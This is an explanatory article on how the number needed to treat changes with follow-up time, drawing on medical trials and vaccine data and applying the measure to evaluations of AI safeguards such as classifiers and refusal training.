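# How the number needed to treat changes over time, and whether one-time evaluations of AI safeguards mislead

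## The number needed to treat and its translation to AI safeguards

The number needed to treat (NNT) is the number of people who must receive a medical treatment, over a stated time, to prevent one additional bad outcome such as a death or a stroke. The lower the NNT, the more of these outcomes the treatment prevents in a group of a given size. When the NNT is high, nearly everyone treated would have fared the same without the treatment. Doctors use the NNT to weigh a drug's benefit against its cost and side effects.

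Developers of AI systems face a similar problem. A safeguard is any measure meant to reduce harm from an AI system, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, a classifier that screens inputs or outputs, a warning, or a human reviewer. Like a preventive drug, it acts on many users or requests that would never have led to harm. Developers often report its effect once, around the time of release, and then rely on it for months while users, attackers and the model itself change. The NNT is defined over a time span, and medical statisticians have spent nearly four decades studying how it changes as that span lengthens. The NNT is not an established metric in AI safety, so what follows applies a medical measure to a new subject.

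### Definition and origin

*An Assessment of Clinically Useful Measures of the Consequences of Treatment* (Laupacis, Sackett and Roberts, 1988) introduced the number needed to treat (NNT) to readers of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The NNT is one divided by the absolute risk reduction, which is the probability of the bad event without the treatment minus the probability with it, over the same period.

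Suissa (2015), in *The Number Needed to Treat*, illustrates the calculation with a trial of a new inhaler for chronic lung disease. Over one year, 15% of patients on placebo have a fatal exacerbation, against 10% of patients who add the inhaler. The absolute risk reduction is 5 percentage points, and

NNT = 1 / (0.15 − 0.10) = 20.

Twenty patients must use the inhaler for one year to prevent one death, and the duration is part of the result. Suissa's counterexample is a pooled analysis of six aspirin trials, which reported that 67 patients must be treated to prevent one death but gave no duration. If the 67 patients take aspirin for a month, preventing one death takes less than six patient-years of treatment. If they take it for 20 years, it takes 1,340. Such omissions are common. *Number needed to treat (NNT) in clinical literature* (Mendes, Alves and Batel-Marques, 2017) examined 51 drug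 studies that reported NNTs in leading medical journals. Thirteen, all meta-analyses, gave no time horizon, and 14 left out the baseline risk (the risk without treatment).

The "one additional" in the definition is a net count. Suppose the inhaler saves seven patients in every hundred and kills two who would otherwise have lived. The difference between the groups is still five in a hundred and the NNT is still 20, although the drug saves about one patient in 14. Mueller and Pearl point out in *Personalized Decision Making* (2022) that when a treatment harms some individuals, the usual formula gives only an upper limit on the number treated per person saved. Safeguards can have this mixed effect too. A filter that stops one user from getting instructions for self-harm may also block another user who was asking how to help a friend.

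### Terms from survival analysis

Survival analysis is the statistics of how long it takes for an event to happen, whether or not the event is a death. If 100 patients start a treatment on the same day and 10 have a stroke within six months, the cumulative incidence at six months is 10%. The survival probability, S(t), is the share who have not had the event by time t, which is 0.90 at six months in this example. In the inhaler trial, the one-year survival probabilities are 0.85 on placebo and 0.90 with the inhaler, and the NNT is 1 divided by the difference between them.

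Now suppose that 9 of the remaining 90 patients have a stroke during the seventh month. The hazard is the rate of the event among those who have not yet had it, so for that month it is 9 in 90, or 10%. (Strictly, the hazard is a rate at an instant, which a monthly figure approximates.) If the hazard is 5% a month in a group that takes a better drug, the hazard ratio between the groups is 0.5. A hazard ratio compares the rates of events at a given moment, whereas an NNT depends on all the events since the start, so the two can change differently over time.

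A unit is censored when its follow-up ends before the event has happened. If a patient moves abroad after four months without a stroke, we know only that her time to a stroke is longer than four months. In a hypothetical one-year trial that Suissa uses for teaching, 60% of the 3,000 patients are censored before the year ends. An AI company similarly loses track of users who close their accounts.

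### Existing uses in AI

No published evaluation of a safeguard on a general-purpose AI model appears to report an NNT. The existing figures for AI come from medical AI, whose researchers already know the measure.

The clearest case is *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI, which paid for it, and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Penda's tool, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to read the clinician's notes in the background during a visit and show a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians had to look at red signals before continuing. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. Independent physicians, who did not know which group a record came from, rated a sample of 5,666 visits for errors. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, an NNT of 18.1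 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors, an NNT of 13.9 visits. AI Consult is a safeguard against human error, not against the model's own behaviour, but the NNT is calculated in the standard way.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) applies the counterpart measure, the number needed to harm, to 31 language models tested on 100 real consultation cases. For each model, it takes the share of cases with at least one severely harmful error, either a dangerous recommendation or a vital omission, and reports the reciprocal. The results range from 4.5 for the worst model to 11.5 for the best. In medicine, the number needed to harm is calculated from the difference between two groups. In the aspirin analysis, for example, 100 patients had to take the drug to cause one bleed that would not otherwise have happened. The NOHARM figure involves no comparison group, so it shows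 only how often cases with severely harmful errors occur.

Wu and colleagues also scored a reference "model" that always recommended reassurance and nothing else, and it made a severe error in about 29% of cases, or one in 3.5. The worst language model made severe errors in about 22% of cases and the best in about 9%. Subtracting these rates from the reference rate changes the meaning of the result, because every model prevented severe errors compared with doing nothing. The proper figure is therefore an NNT of roughly 16 cases for the worst model and 5 for the best. These scores come from a chosen set of cases, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading them as event rates in real clinics.

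Other evaluations report the probabilities needed to calculate an NNT but don't calculate it. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) compares chatbots with a safety layer switched on and off, and gives the probability of a poor response in each condition along with odds ratios. One side effect it examines is over-escalation, in which a chatbot treats a conversation as more of an emergency than it is. For the model Qwen3.5-27B, over-escalation was 1.7 percentage points more likely with the layer on, with a 95% interval from 4.3 points less likely to 10 points more likely. Inverting the central estimate gives one extra over-escalation in about 59. However, the interval includes zero, and the inverse of zero is infinite. The data fit anything from one over-escalation prevented in 23 to one caused in 10, including no effect. When the interval includes zero, the difference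 in percentage points is easier to read than an NNT.

### Five choices

Calculating an NNT for a safeguard requires defining the safeguard, the unit that receives it, the harmful event, the comparison without the safeguard, and the time scale.

The unit might be a user, a conversation, a single request or a whole deployment. If one request in 1,000 leads to harm without a safeguard and one in 10,000 with it, the absolute risk reduction is 0.0009 and the NNT is 1,111 requests. If each user sends 100 independent requests a month, the same safeguard lowers a user's chance of being involved in at least one harmful event that month from 9.5% to 1.0%, and the NNT is about 12 users for one month. Too large a unit can hide a real effect. The clinicians in the Nairobi study saw a median of about 400 patients each, and treatment errors were so frequent that practically every clinician would make at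 least one with or without AI Consult. The NNT was 13.9 visits, but if the event were "at least one treatment error" per clinician, the risk reduction would be close to zero and the NNT would be very large.

Calculating a safeguard's NNT requires defining what counts as the safeguard, because many systems stack several and their order affects the result. If one request in 100 would lead to harm from an unprotected model, a classifier that stops 90% of that harm has an NNT of 111 requests. If the same classifier sits behind refusal training that has already removed 90% of the harm, its NNT is 1,111, because there is less harm left to prevent. Mendes and colleagues state the general rule for medicine that an NNT describes a particular comparison, not a therapy.

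Whether a tool shows a benefit can depend on which event is counted. The NNT of 13.9 for AI Consult is based on treatment errors that physicians identified when reading patient records, and two physicians reading the same record agreed only modestly better than chance on whether it contained one. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports a later randomised trial of AI Consult, with more than 9,600 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics. Clinical decisions improved again. But according to ReachMD, a medical news outlet, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant, so there is no NNT to quote for treatment failure. AI safety evaluations have the same gap between proxy and harm, because a model's forbidden answers are much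 easier to count than any injuries that follow from them.

Control clinicians in the Kenyan trial used the same records system with the AI feature disabled, according to ReachMD, which made the comparison clean. For misuse of a general model, an assistant with safeguards could be compared with either an assistant without them or no AI assistant. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a template for arguing that a system is safe enough to release, has the developer estimate risk in all three situations. If the risk were measured in expected deaths per year, the estimates could be, with invented figures, 100 with no assistant, 160 with an unprotected assistant and 110 with a protected one. The safeguards would then prevent 50 deaths a year relative to the unprotected assistant, but releasing the protected assistant would still add 10 relative to having no assistant.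 An NNT for the safeguards uses the first difference, while the template's final output is the second, which bears on whether to release the assistant at all.

The last decision is when the follow-up period starts and how long it lasts. For a patient, it starts with the first dose. For a user, it could start at sign-up or, for everybody, on the day the model was released. The choice matters for a user who joins six months after release, because attackers have already had half a year to study the safeguard. Many tests of safeguards have no follow-up period at all, because they send a fixed set of prompts and end with the replies. A complete statement would be something like "12 users must have the output classifier switched on for their first month, rather than use the same model with it off, to prevent one user from receiving dangerous instructions."

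### From a blocking rate to an NNT

Developers more often publish a blocking rate, the share of harmful requests that a safeguard stops. It is a relative measure whose denominator contains only harmful requests, whereas an NNT is a count of all the units that receive the safeguard, harmless ones included. The bridge between them is the baseline risk. When events are rare,

NNT ≈ 1 / (baseline risk × fraction of events prevented).

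A safeguard with a 90% blocking rate has an NNT of 11 if one unit in ten would otherwise come to harm, and 1,111 if one in a thousand would.

| Fraction prevented | Baseline risk 1 in 10 | Baseline risk 1 in 1,000 | Baseline risk 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| 90% | 11 | 1,111 | 111,111 |
| 99% | 10 | 1,010 | 101,010 |

Doctors know this pattern from blood pressure drugs. *The number needed to treat* (Cook and Sackett, 1995) reports that treatment cut the risk of stroke by 40% in patients with moderate hypertension and in those with mild hypertension. Over five years, the risk fell from 20% to 12% in the moderate group, an NNT of 13, and from 1.5% to 0.9% in the mild group, an NNT of 167. The Nairobi figures show the same pattern within one tool. AI Consult reduced treatment errors by a smaller fraction than diagnostic errors, but its NNT was lower for treatment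 errors because they were more common to begin with. The published numbers imply a baseline of about 57% of visits for treatment errors, against 35% for diagnostic errors.

The table also shows a weakness of the NNT. Raising a safeguard's effectiveness from 90% to 99% barely changes the NNT, but it cuts the residual risk (the risk that remains with the safeguard in place) to a tenth of what it was. Residual risk is therefore more useful for comparing two strong safeguards.

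The formula uses the fraction of events prevented. A safeguard's blocking rate equals that fraction only under favourable conditions, because some blocked requests would have caused no harm anyway and some blocked users try again. If a safeguard stops each attempt with 90% probability, independently of the others, a user who makes ten attempts gets through at least once 65% of the time, so the safeguard prevents only 35% of events for such users. If one user in a thousand is that persistent and would otherwise do harm, the NNT is about 2,870 users, rather than the 1,111 implied by the 90% blocking rate.

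## Why the number changes when the effect is constant

A persistent user's chance of getting past a filter at least once grows with each attempt, even though the filter works equally well every time. Risks also accumulate over months and years, so an NNT depends on the length of follow-up even when the intervention's effect is constant. The NNT falls at first, then rises again if follow-up lasts long enough.

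### The NNT as a function of time

Let S0(t) be the survival probability of the unprotected group, which goes without the intervention, and S1(t) that of the protected group. The difference between them is the absolute risk reduction by time t, so

NNT(t) = 1 / (S1(t) − S0(t)).

The denominator of NNT(t) is the vertical gap between the two survival curves at time t. In *Calculation of NNTs in RCTs with time-to-event outcomes*, Hildebrandt, Vervölgyi and Bender (2009) interpret NNT(t) as the average number of patients who must be treated for one more patient to be event-free at time t. This is more accurate than "one event prevented", because the extra patient may still have the event later.

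If the hazard ratio is constant, the unprotected group's curve is enough to calculate the NNT. Call the hazard ratio θ, and let H(t) be the cumulative hazard, which is the unprotected group's hazard added up from the start to time t. Survival analysis gives S0(t) = e^(−H(t)). An intervention that multiplies the hazard by θ at every moment also multiplies the total by θ, so S1(t) = e^(−θH(t)), which equals S0(t)^θ. The result is a formula that Mendes and colleagues take from the statisticians Altman and Andersen:

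NNT(t) = 1 / (S0(t)^θ − S0(t)).

Suppose 81% of a control group are event-free after two years and the hazard ratio is 0.5. The square root of 0.81 is 0.90, so 90% of the treated group should be event-free, and the two-year NNT is 1 / 0.09, or about 11.

### An example with constant hazards

If the baseline hazard is 0.02 a month and an intervention halves it (θ = 0.5), the survival probabilities after t months are e^(−0.02t) without the intervention and e^(−0.01t) with it.

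| Month | Event-free without intervention | Event-free with intervention | NNT | Fraction of events prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | 99.0% | 102 | 50% |
| 12 | 78.7% | 88.7% | 10 | 47% |
| 36 | 48.7% | 69.8% | 4.7 | 41% |
| 69 | 25.2% | 50.2% | 4.0 | 33% |
| 120 | 9.1% | 30.1% | 4.8 | 23% |
| 240 | 0.8% | 9.1% | 12 | 8% |

The intervention halves the hazard in every month from 1 to 240, but its cumulative NNT, which counts all events from the start up to time t, can be 102, 4 or 12 depending on t. It is high at one month because only 2% of unprotected units have had the event by then, which leaves little to prevent. A current-period NNT covers only one later interval, among units that are still event-free. In this example it is 102 for every month, as one would expect from a constant effect.

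The fraction of events prevented also falls, from half to a twelfth. Each unit counts only once, at its first event, and the unprotected group gradually runs out of units that haven't yet had one. The protected group has more of these units left, so its total partly catches up. If a company tracked the share of its users who had ever come to harm, its safeguard's measured effectiveness could therefore fall from 50% to 33% in under six years, even though the safeguard had not weakened.

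Both movements appear in *Estimation of causal effect measures with the R-package stdReg* (Sjölander, 2018), whose example data cover 2,982 women in the Netherlands with primary breast cancer. The event is death or relapse. Among women who had not received chemotherapy, the NNT for giving it to them was 68.6 at 10 months and 13.8 at 60 months. Over the same period, the fraction of all deaths and relapses that chemotherapy for everyone would have prevented fell from 18.4% to 14.2%. Sjölander used Cox regression, a standard method that in its usual form assumes a constant hazard ratio, so both changes come from the accumulation of events. The falling NNT is therefore not evidence that the treatment works better with time, nor is the falling fraction evidence that it wears off. The women were not randomised, so the estimates rely on Sjölander's adjustment for age, tumour size and other differences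 between those who had chemotherapy and those who did not.

### The turning point

The NNT is lowest when the gap between the survival curves is widest. With a constant baseline hazard λ, the gap is e^(−θλt) − e^(−λt). Setting its derivative to zero gives

λe^(−λt) = θλe^(−θλt).

The left side is the rate of new events in the unprotected group, as a share of the units that started, and the right side is the same rate in the protected group. Dividing both sides by λe^(−θλt) leaves e^(−λ(1−θ)t) = θ, and taking logarithms gives the turning point:

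t* = −ln θ / (λ(1 − θ)).

In the example, t* is 0.693 / (0.02 × 0.5), or about 69 months. If each group started with 1,000 units, about 250 unprotected units and 500 protected units are still event-free at that point. The monthly event rates are 2% and 1%, so each group has about five new events that month. Until then, the unprotected group has more new events each month, so the gap in total events widens. After month 69, the protected group has more because it has more event-free units left, and the gap narrows.

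Argyropoulos (2021), in *Comments on "On the clinical meaningfulness of a treatment's effect"*, shows that the result holds for any continuous baseline hazard, not only a constant one, if λ stands for its average up to the time in question. The NNT reaches its minimum when S0, the share of unprotected units still event-free, has fallen to θ^(1/(1−θ)). For a hazard ratio of 0.5 that share is 25%, so three quarters of unprotected units must have had the event. For a hazard ratio of 0.1 it is about 8%. The share is highest, at about 37%, for an intervention with almost no effect, so the NNT cannot start to rise until at least 63% of unprotected units have had the event.

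For rare harms, then, the late rise has little practical importance. If one user in 1,000 had a harmful event each month and a safeguard cut that hazard by 90%, the NNT would keep falling for about 213 years. The rise matters more with determined attackers, because most of them will eventually succeed. If attackers on an unprotected model succeed at a rate of 0.5 a week and a safeguard cuts that hazard by 90%, the NNT reaches its minimum of 1.4 attackers after about five weeks and rises to 3.7 by week 26.

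### Prevention and delay

By month 240 in the example, 99% of unprotected units and 91% of protected units have had the event. The intervention still halves the hazard, but it has delayed far more events than it has prevented. If the hazards stayed constant forever, every unit would eventually have the event, so the intervention would not permanently prevent any events.

Lytsy, Berglund and Sundström (2012), in *A proposal for an additional clinical trial outcome measure*, suggest measuring this delay directly. They use the horizontal gap between the survival curves, which is the time between the two groups reaching the same cumulative incidence, whereas the NNT uses the vertical gap. Halving a constant hazard doubles the time needed to reach any given incidence. Half the unprotected units have had the event by month 35, and half the protected units by month 69, a delay of almost three years.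 The unprotected group reaches 91% at month 120 and the protected group at month 240, a delay of ten years. Between months 69 and 240, the NNT triples, which makes the protection look worse, even though the delay also more than triples.

Lytsy and colleagues apply the measure to a trial of a cholesterol-lowering statin in people with coronary heart disease. Treatment did not delay deaths during the first year. The delay was about six months after three years and about a year by the end of the trial. They argue that preventive drugs for chronic disease mostly postpone events, and that absolute measures such as the NNT can suggest that a small group of patients gets the whole benefit while the rest get nothing. Comparing probabilities cannot establish that the benefit is divided this way, because every treated patient might gain a little, many of them only after the trial has ended.

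The same ambiguity applies to a safeguard against misuse. An NNT for the first month counts an attacker who has not yet succeeded the same as one who never will. A delay can be valuable if it gives the developer time to notice the attacker and close the account, but nearly worthless if the attacker needs only one answer and is in no hurry. However, delay poorly describes a safeguard's effect on harms that most users would never meet, and Lytsy and colleagues themselves consider the concept best suited to inevitable outcomes such as death.

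### How the choice of time can reverse a ranking

Vertical and horizontal gaps can also rank two treatments differently. In *Is the Median PFS Difference Meaningful for Assessing Treatment Effect?*, Snapinn describes two hypothetical trials with the same hazard ratio of 0.6 but a much higher baseline hazard in trial B than in trial A. (PFS is progression-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer getting worse.) After one year, the absolute risk reduction is 3.7 percentage points in trial A and 14.9 in trial B, so B looks far better. But the treatment adds five years to median survival in trial A and only nine months in trial B. Snapinn concludes that the two absolute measures contradict each other and that the hazard ratio is the best guide to whether an effect matters to patients.

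Replying to an earlier version of this argument by Snapinn and Jiang, Argyropoulos points out that the contradiction depends on the time point used for the NNT. The baseline hazards, 10% a year in trial A and 60% a year in trial B, are enough to calculate both NNTs for any year.

| Year | NNT in trial A | NNT in trial B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 6.7 |
| 4.6 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 11 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 40 |

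Someone who wanted to favour either treatment could do so by choosing the year, without altering any data. At the turning points, which come after about 2 years in trial B and 13 in trial A, both NNTs are 5.4. Argyropoulos notes that the NNT at the turning point depends on the hazard ratio alone. The formula is

NNT(t*) = 1 / ((1 − θ) × θ^(θ/(1−θ))).

An NNT read at that moment therefore adds nothing to the hazard ratio. Snapinn favors relying on the hazard ratio partly because the lifetime cost of each year of life gained depends only on the price of treatment and the hazard ratio. According to Argyropoulos, this is strictly true only when hazards are constant, and both relative and absolute measures should stay in use. Safeguards seem to need both kinds of measure too. A developer can't tell from a hazard ratio of 0.6 whether the safeguard spares ten users or ten thousand. But comparing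 two safeguards by NNT requires the same follow-up period for both, and preferably more than one period, especially if one safeguard was tested on persistent attackers and the other on ordinary users.

### Converting an NNT to another period

Multiplying a five-year NNT by five to get a one-year NNT assumes that preventing one event always takes the same amount of person-time (the number of people multiplied by the time each spends on treatment). In the constant-hazard example, the hazards differ by 0.01 a month, so the assumed amount would be 100 unit-months, such as 100 units for one month or 50 for two. Hildebrandt and colleagues say NNTs can be calculated this way only if the difference between the hazards is constant and events are rare, for instance below 5%.

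The need for rare events follows from the formula for the gap. When the cumulative hazard H is small,

S1 − S0 ≈ (1 − θ)H × (1 − (1 + θ)H/2).

With constant hazards, (1 − θ)H grows in proportion to time, as the shortcut requires. The shortcut's error comes from the second factor. For a hazard ratio of 0.5, this factor makes the gap smaller than the shortcut gives, by less than 4% when 5% of unprotected units have had the event and by 16% at month 12 of the example, when 21% have had it.

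The shortcut works in an example from a published exchange about hormone replacement therapy. De Lemos (2005), in *NNT for studies with long-term follow-up*, objected to a tutorial that calculated NNTs from simple event counts, and recommended using the hazard ratio for studies with long follow-up. Three of the tutorial's authors and a colleague agreed, but replied that differences in baseline risk matter much more than the choice of method. They used data from the Women's Health Initiative, a large randomised trial in which 44 of 8,506 women on hormones broke a hip over an average of 5.2 years, against 62 of 8,102 on placebo. The NNT was 403 for 5.2 years, and they multiplied by five to get about 2,000 for one year. Fewer than 1% of the women had a hip fracture, so the shortcut introduces little error. Multiplying by the full 5.2 gives 2,097, and an exact calculation with constant hazards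 gives 2,086. Both figures assume that hormones protect bones as well in the first year as in the fifth, which cannot be checked from the totals.

The shortcut quickly becomes inaccurate when events are common. Dividing Sjölander's 10-month NNT of 68.6 by six gives 11.4 for 60 months, but the model gives 13.8. In the inhaler trial, one-year survival was 90% with the inhaler and 85% without, so the NNT was 20. Dividing by five gives a five-year NNT of 4. But if both hazards stay constant, five-year survival is the one-year probability raised to the fifth power. That is 59.0% with the inhaler and 44.4% without, so the NNT is 6.8.

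The shortcut can even produce an impossible NNT. The safeguard that reduces harm from one request in 1,000 to one in 10,000 has an NNT of about 12 users for one month if each user sends 100 requests a month. Dividing by twelve gives slightly less than one user for a year, which would mean that protecting one user prevents harm to more than one. Raising the monthly survival probabilities to the twelfth power instead gives 88.7% with the safeguard and 30.1% without, for an NNT of 1.7 users. Counted per request, the NNT is 1,111 in every month. A test that sends single prompts can estimate this per-request figure, but converting it to a per-user figure requires knowing how many requests people send and assuming that the safeguard is as reliable on the last request as on the first.

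## Effects that fade, grow or reverse

Attackers weaken a filter when they share a way around it, and developers can strengthen it by retraining it on new attacks. A constant hazard ratio leaves out these changes because it implies that a safeguard works as well in its second year as on its first day. The formula for the NNT therefore has to allow the effect to change over time.

### Cumulative and current-period NNT

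Let e(t) be the fraction of the hazard that an intervention removes at time t. A unit that would face the baseline hazard λ(t) without the intervention faces (1 − e(t))λ(t) with it. Adding up this reduced hazard from the start to time t gives the survival probability of the protected group:

S1(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ (1 − e(u))λ(u) du).

Here exp is the exponential function, written out to avoid confusion with e(t), and u ranges over the times from 0 to t. Setting e(u) to zero gives S0(t), the curve of the unprotected group. The fraction can also fall below zero, which means the intervention raises the hazard at that point.

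When events are rare, the gap between the two curves is close to

S1(t) − S0(t) ≈ ∫₀ᵗ e(u)λ(u) du,

which is the number of events prevented per unit up to time t. The cumulative NNT is one divided by this total. The current-period NNT for a single month is one divided by that month's contribution, or roughly 1 / (e(t)λ(t)) if λ is a monthly rate. As long as e(t) is above zero, every month adds something to the total. The cumulative NNT can therefore keep improving after protection has nearly gone, in the way that ever smaller deposits still raise a bank balance.

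### A fading safeguard and an improving one

Suppose that one user in 1,000 would have a harmful event each month without a safeguard. The safeguard prevents 90% of these events at first, but its effect has a half-life of six months, so e(t) = 0.9 × 2^(−t/6). The integral works out as

∫₀ᵗ e(u) du = 0.9 × (6 / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−t/6)) = 7.79 × (1 − 2^(−t/6)).

At 12 months this is 5.84, so a year of fading protection has prevented as much harm as 5.84 months of perfect protection. Multiplying 5.84 by the monthly risk of 0.001 and taking the reciprocal gives a cumulative NNT of 171.

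Another safeguard might start out worse but improve. If it prevents 50% of events at first and the gap to 95% halves every three months, then e(t) = 0.95 − 0.45 × 2^(−t/3), and its cumulative NNT at 12 months is 104.

| Month | Fading: cumulative NNT | Fading: current-period NNT | Improving: cumulative NNT | Improving: current-period NNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,177 | 1,247 | 1,824 | 1,687 |
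| 6 | 257 | 2,222 | 236 | 1,194 |
| 12 | 171 | 4,444 | 104 | 1,085 |
| 24 | 137 | 17,778 | 48 | 1,055 |

The current-period figures cover one month of use at the safeguard's strength at that time. At month 24, the fading safeguard prevents less than 6% of events, and about 17,800 users would need to have it for a month to prevent one event. Yet its cumulative NNT has improved by a fifth since month 12. Among 10,000 users, it prevents about 58 events in the first year and 15 in the second.

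Cumulative NNT falls in both columns, so a developer can't tell from a falling cumulative NNT which kind of safeguard is in place. The improving safeguard is the stronger one after about ten weeks, but its cumulative NNT takes five months to match the other safeguard's because it prevented fewer events at the beginning.

The rare-event approximation makes little difference here. The exact formula gives 140 instead of 137 for the fading safeguard at month 24. With the exact formula, the safeguard's cumulative NNT starts to rise after about 41 months, compared with 213 years if the effect stayed at 90%.

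A cumulative NNT suits a decision about the whole period, such as whether the safeguard was worth building, but it can be badly misleading for a decision about next month. If the safeguard weakens with time since release, a user who signs up at month 24 gets only the protection that remains. The NNT for that user's first year is about 2,740, compared with 171 for someone who joined on the day of release.

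### Benefits that arrive late

Some drugs take time to work. Mengozzi, Tricò and Natali (2020), in *A novel method for interpreting survival analysis data*, digitised the published curves of three large heart trials and measured how much event-free time each treatment gained. In the HOPE trial, which compared the blood-pressure drug ramipril with placebo, the curves took longer to separate than in the other two. The equation that Mengozzi and colleagues fitted to HOPE gives the event-free months gained per 100 patients after t months as 0.0335t² − 0.186t. The slope of that equation is the gap between the curves, in percentage points:

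gap = 0.067t − 0.186.

The gap between the groups opens only after about three months. The NNT is 162 at one year, 70 at two years and 33 at four. Under constant hazards, it would halve between the first and second year. It falls by more than that because the first year includes months with no benefit.

In PROVE-IT, a trial of a high dose of one statin against a standard dose of another, the same calculation gives NNTs of 47 at one year and 29 at two. The NNT fell by much less than half, which fits an early benefit, an early peak in the patients' risk, or both. But events in PROVE-IT were common, which slows the fall in the NNT even when the effect is constant. An equation of this form also always yields a gap that changes in a straight line, so it can show that ramipril's effect started late but not whether it kept growing afterwards.

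### Three trials with changing NNTs

In real trials, NNTs both rise and fall over time. *An alternative approach for estimating the number needed to treat* (Yang and Yin, 2019) reconstructed patient data from the published curves of three trials and calculated the NNT at five time points in each.

| Trial | Event | NNT at successive times |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate surgery | Death from prostate cancer | 47.6 at 5 years, 18.2 at 10, 13.5 at 15, 8.8 at 20, 8.8 at 23 |
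| Atezolizumab | Cancer progression or death | 10.1 at 6 months, 15.6 at 12, 29.4 at 15, 29.4 at 21, 55.6 at 24 |
| Caplacizumab | Return to a normal platelet count | 16.9 at 1 day, 4.6 at 3, 23.8 at 12, 23.8 at 16, −52.6 at 20 |

**Prostate surgery.** Between 1989 and 1999, Scandinavian researchers randomly assigned 695 men with localised prostate cancer to surgical removal of the prostate or watchful waiting, and followed them until the end of 2017. Much of the fall in the NNT from 47.6 to 8.8 would have happened with a constant effect. If the gap between the groups had kept widening at its average rate over the first five years, the NNT would have been 24 at 10 years, 16 at 15 and 12 at 20. The observed figures are lower, so the benefit grew faster in later years. Yang and Yin likewise find no significant effect in the first four years.

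This could mean that surgery prevented a growing fraction of deaths, or that it prevented a constant fraction while the number of men dying of prostate cancer each year rose. We can't tell which from the NNTs, and the five-year figure is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from one death prevented for every 22 men treated to one death caused for every 333.

Between years 20 and 23 the NNT did not change, because the gap between the groups stayed at 11.4 percentage points. Yang and Yin argue that this is hard to explain to patients, since the men saved by surgery gained three more years of life in that time. They prefer an NNT based on the restricted mean survival time, which is the average event-free time up to a chosen date.

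**Atezolizumab.** The second trial, IMpassion130, tested the immune therapy atezolizumab in about 900 patients with advanced triple-negative breast cancer. All of them received nab-paclitaxel chemotherapy, half with atezolizumab and half with placebo. The NNT rose from 10.1 at six months to 55.6 at two years. This could happen even if the drug's effect stayed constant, because the cancer progresses quickly and an NNT rises late in follow-up, once most patients have progressed or died. *Current and future immunotherapy for breast cancer* reports a median time to progression or death of 7.2 months with atezolizumab and 5.5 months without, and a hazard ratio of 0.80, so most patients had the event long before month 24.

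For a rough check using these two numbers, suppose the placebo group had a constant hazard and a median time to event of 5.5 months, and atezolizumab cut that hazard by 20% throughout.

| Month | Placebo patients still event-free | Expected NNT if the effect is constant | Observed NNT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47% | 13 | 10.1 |
| 12 | 22% | 13 | 15.6 |
| 15 | 15% | 14 | 29.4 |
| 21 | 7% | 20 | 29.4 |
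| 24 | 5% | 25 | 55.6 |

A constant effect would nearly double the NNT between months 12 and 24. The observed NNT rose by more, so the drug's effect may also have faded. However, the median follow-up was only 12.9 months, and the late figures are based on few patients. At month 24, the 95% interval for the risk difference runs from 7.5 percentage points in favour of atezolizumab to 3.9 points against it. A constant effect predicts 4.0 points in favour, which is inside the interval, as are the predictions for the other four times. The trial therefore gives no good reason to conclude that the effect faded, though fading remains possible.

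Deaths come later than progression, so more patients are still at risk in the later months when the outcome is death. *Combinatorial Strategies With PD-1/PD-L1 Immune Checkpoint Blockade for Breast Cancer Therapy* reports that 28.1% of the atezolizumab group and 24.9% of the placebo group were alive at 36 months, an NNT of 31. This could indicate a lasting benefit, but the hazard ratio for death, 0.87, was not statistically distinguishable from 1.

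Caplacizumab is a drug for acquired thrombotic thrombocytopenic purpura, a clotting disorder that uses up the blood's platelets. The trial measured how soon 145 patients returned to a normal platelet count. The sign of an NNT depends on whether the event is good or bad. Recovery is good, so an NNT of 4.6 at day 3 means that, for every 4.6 patients treated, one more had recovered by then than on placebo. The NNT of −52.6 at day 20 means that, for every 53 patients treated, one fewer had recovered by then than on placebo.

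Nearly everyone in both groups had recovered by day 20, and a difference of 1.9 percentage points amounts to one or two patients in a group of about 72, so the result does not show that the drug started to do harm. The 95% interval runs from one additional recovery for every 15 patients treated to one fewer for every 9.5. Yang and Yin point out that at the end of the trial, the average time to recovery was still shorter with caplacizumab.

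The jump in the NNT from 23.8 to −52.6 also exaggerates a modest change. The difference in recovery went from 4.2 percentage points in favour of the drug to 1.9 against it, passing through zero, where the NNT is infinite. Plotting the risk difference over time is therefore better than plotting the NNT for a safeguard whose effect might reverse.

### A vaccine with a half-life of six months

Some of the best measurements of fading protection come from vaccine studies, because researchers often follow the same people for years after a fixed number of doses. The vaccine equivalent of the NNT is the number needed to vaccinate (NNV). *Efficacy and Safety of the RTS,S/AS01 Malaria Vaccine during 18 Months* reports that, in young infants in Africa, the vaccine prevented 47% of malaria episodes in the first six months after the third dose, 23% in the next six and 12% in the six after that. Its efficacy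 roughly halved every six months, like that of the invented safeguard.

Infants in the control group had 0.92 episodes a year. If these were spread evenly over the 18 months, the NNVs would be as follows.

| Months after third dose | Efficacy | NNV for the period | Cumulative NNV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 47% | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 7–12 | 23% | 9.5 | 3.1 |
| 13–18 | 12% | 18 | 2.7 |

The NNV for each period roughly doubles while the cumulative NNV keeps falling. The even spread is an approximation. The measured rates for the full 18 months, 0.92 episodes a year without the vaccine and 0.71 with it, give a cumulative NNV of 3.2. These NNVs count episodes rather than infected children, since one child can have malaria several times.

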